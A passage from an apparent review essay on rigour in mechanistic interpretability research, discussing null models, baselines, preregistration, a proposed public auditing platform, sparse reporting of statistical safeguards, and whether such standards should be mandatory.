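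Sarpong and Commey give two short invented reports, one of which shows that a complete form can still leave out important information. It describes integrated gradients on an image classifier, with a blurred image as the baseline, and gives an insertion score of 0.74. Insertion scores depend heavily on the image the test starts from, as Sarpong and Commey explain, but the report omits this detail. It also omits the score for a random ranking of the pixels, without which 0.74 means little.

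Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state the exact quantity a study estimates, the interventions that would measure it, and the rival explanations that the evidence can't exclude. For example, a paper might claim that a layer controls whether a model refuses harmful requests. If the layer's activations predict refusals, refusal is decodable from the layer. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the layer has an effect under the tested conditions. Neither result shows that the layer is the refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for a new attack. Stating claims this precisely would narrow many published ones without new experiments, but it only re-examines existing evidence, so it can't reveal that a measurement was wrong.

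### A shared platform for audits

Lan and colleagues propose a website where researchers would post replications, failed replications, criticisms and half-finished results. They could also debate guidelines there, which anyone could revise. Each claim would link to the experiments and assumptions behind it. If one of these turned out to be false, the platform would mark the claim as doubtful and alert those who follow it. Contributors would build a public record of reviews, which is meant to reward work that now earns little credit.

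Lan and colleagues' auditing platform has no users yet. They demonstrate it on an invented study of a model that flags possible heart attacks. The auditors reproduce the study's main results but find that it measured success only by the probability of the label "urgent". When they compare the logits of "urgent" and "non-urgent" instead, several components no longer seem to matter. The flaw is realistic, since Zhang and Nanda had shown that the choice of metric can change which components look important. But because the study was invented, the audit did not change any published claim.

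Lan and colleagues give better evidence of a need when they describe where catches are reported now. They cite a LessWrong comment by a researcher who reran the indirect-object circuit through causal scrubbing and recovered only fractions of the original effect. The researcher was unsure how to interpret the numbers, and the result stayed in the comment thread. They also cite a Twitter discussion about SAEs trained on random networks, in which Samuel Marks wrote that "this experiment" had been done at least three times, presumably meaning the comparison with random networks. If so, several teams had run an important control before most of the field heard about it.

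### How often do researchers run these checks?

We found no count of how many interpretability papers use null models, random baselines or preregistration. The closest we found is a survey in *Position* (2026), a different paper from the one by Joshi and colleagues. It used a language model to answer questions about explainability papers at three large machine-learning conferences, and classed about 19% of the papers as mechanistic interpretability.

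Counts of safeguard use in neighbouring fields are low, though they are old or indirect. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) searched the 194 papers accepted at one of those conferences, ICLR, in 2017. About 180 had a section on experiments, but only 11 contained the phrase "confidence interval", and another 11 contained a term from hypothesis testing. The search could miss papers that showed error bars without using the phrase. *NIPS* (2018) reviewed papers from another of the conferences and found that the vast majority reported no uninformed baseline, such as guessing. *Supervised machine learning for microbiomics* (2024) found that 11 of 74 studies comparing models supported any of their claims with a statistical test.

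The only figure from interpretability itself comes from the small audit by Bai and colleagues, where four of the ten human-written repositories had no adequate measure of uncertainty.

### Why a thin record is hard to read

A safeguard with few documented catches may be one that hardly anyone uses. It may also work so well that authors fix their errors before publication and never mention them, or it may be too weak to find errors at all. Suppose 100 papers contain 20 false claims. Three very different situations then produce the same public record:

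| Situation | Papers using the safeguard | Errors it finds when used | Catches made public | Expected public catches | False claims left in print |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely used | 5% | 80% | All | 0.8 | 19.2 |
| Fixed quietly | 100% | 80% | 5% | 0.8 | 4 |
| Too weak | 100% | 4% | All | 0.8 | 19.2 |

(The last column assumes that authors drop every claim the safeguard finds to be false.)

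There is some evidence for each explanation. The low counts from neighbouring fields suggest that the safeguards are little used. Quiet fixes are almost invisible, and Chen and colleagues' are public only because they chose to describe withdrawing two results of an earlier draft. The safeguards may also be weak, since McCann's guaranteed passes show that a formal test can lose all its power during a project without anyone intending it.

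Public logs like the one kept for *Natural Ungrokking* would reveal corrections that otherwise go unreported. Measuring how reliably a safeguard catches errors would require planting known errors in studies and counting how many it finds.

### Should standards be compulsory?

Lan and colleagues give other reasons for common standards besides the dispute over permutation networks. Reviewers from outside the field don't know which controls to ask for, and people who might rely on interpretability in medicine or finance can't tell a sound study from a weak one. Lan and colleagues also cite the EU's AI Act, which requires that those who deploy certain systems can interpret the output, and the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's requirement that lenders give specific reasons for refusing credit. They acknowledge, however, that these rules don't specify a method, so the rules don't call for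 this kind of research in particular.

The usual objection to requiring these checks is the computation they need. Méloux and colleagues reply that methods applied to a finished model need no retraining, and that several null models take a single pass through the network or less. That is true of a probe or a patching experiment, but ROAR retrains the network many times, and researchers have to train SAEs again for every random network. A uniform rule would be hardest for small teams that study large models.

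Another objection is that the field is too young. Even Lan and colleagues propose only minimal guidelines that stay open to revision, and they say nobody should trust an audit system until it has been tested in practice. They still want to start early, because research will be harder to organize once there is much more of it. That supports drafting standards now but gives little reason to enforce them.

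The most serious objection is that safeguards can give false assurance. Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can make a study look rigorous. In McCann's table, for example, a reader who saw only the pass marks would count three successes out of four, but all three were automatic. Statistical labels carry the same risk. *Not All Claims are Created Equal* (2019) surveyed researchers in language processing and found that they had substantial difficulty interpreting p-values. Requiring everyone to report a p-value would spread that confusion, but requiring authors to report every check they ran, including the failures, would at least give readers something to judge.

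Any rule needs to leave room for exploratory work, because researchers can't register a hypothesis they haven't thought of yet. Méloux and colleagues exempt exploratory work from their framework for this reason. The exemption is easy to abuse if authors can claim it after a test has failed. *Not One Belief* handled this well by reporting both failed hypotheses and labelling everything else exploratory, except two later studies that it had also registered in advance.
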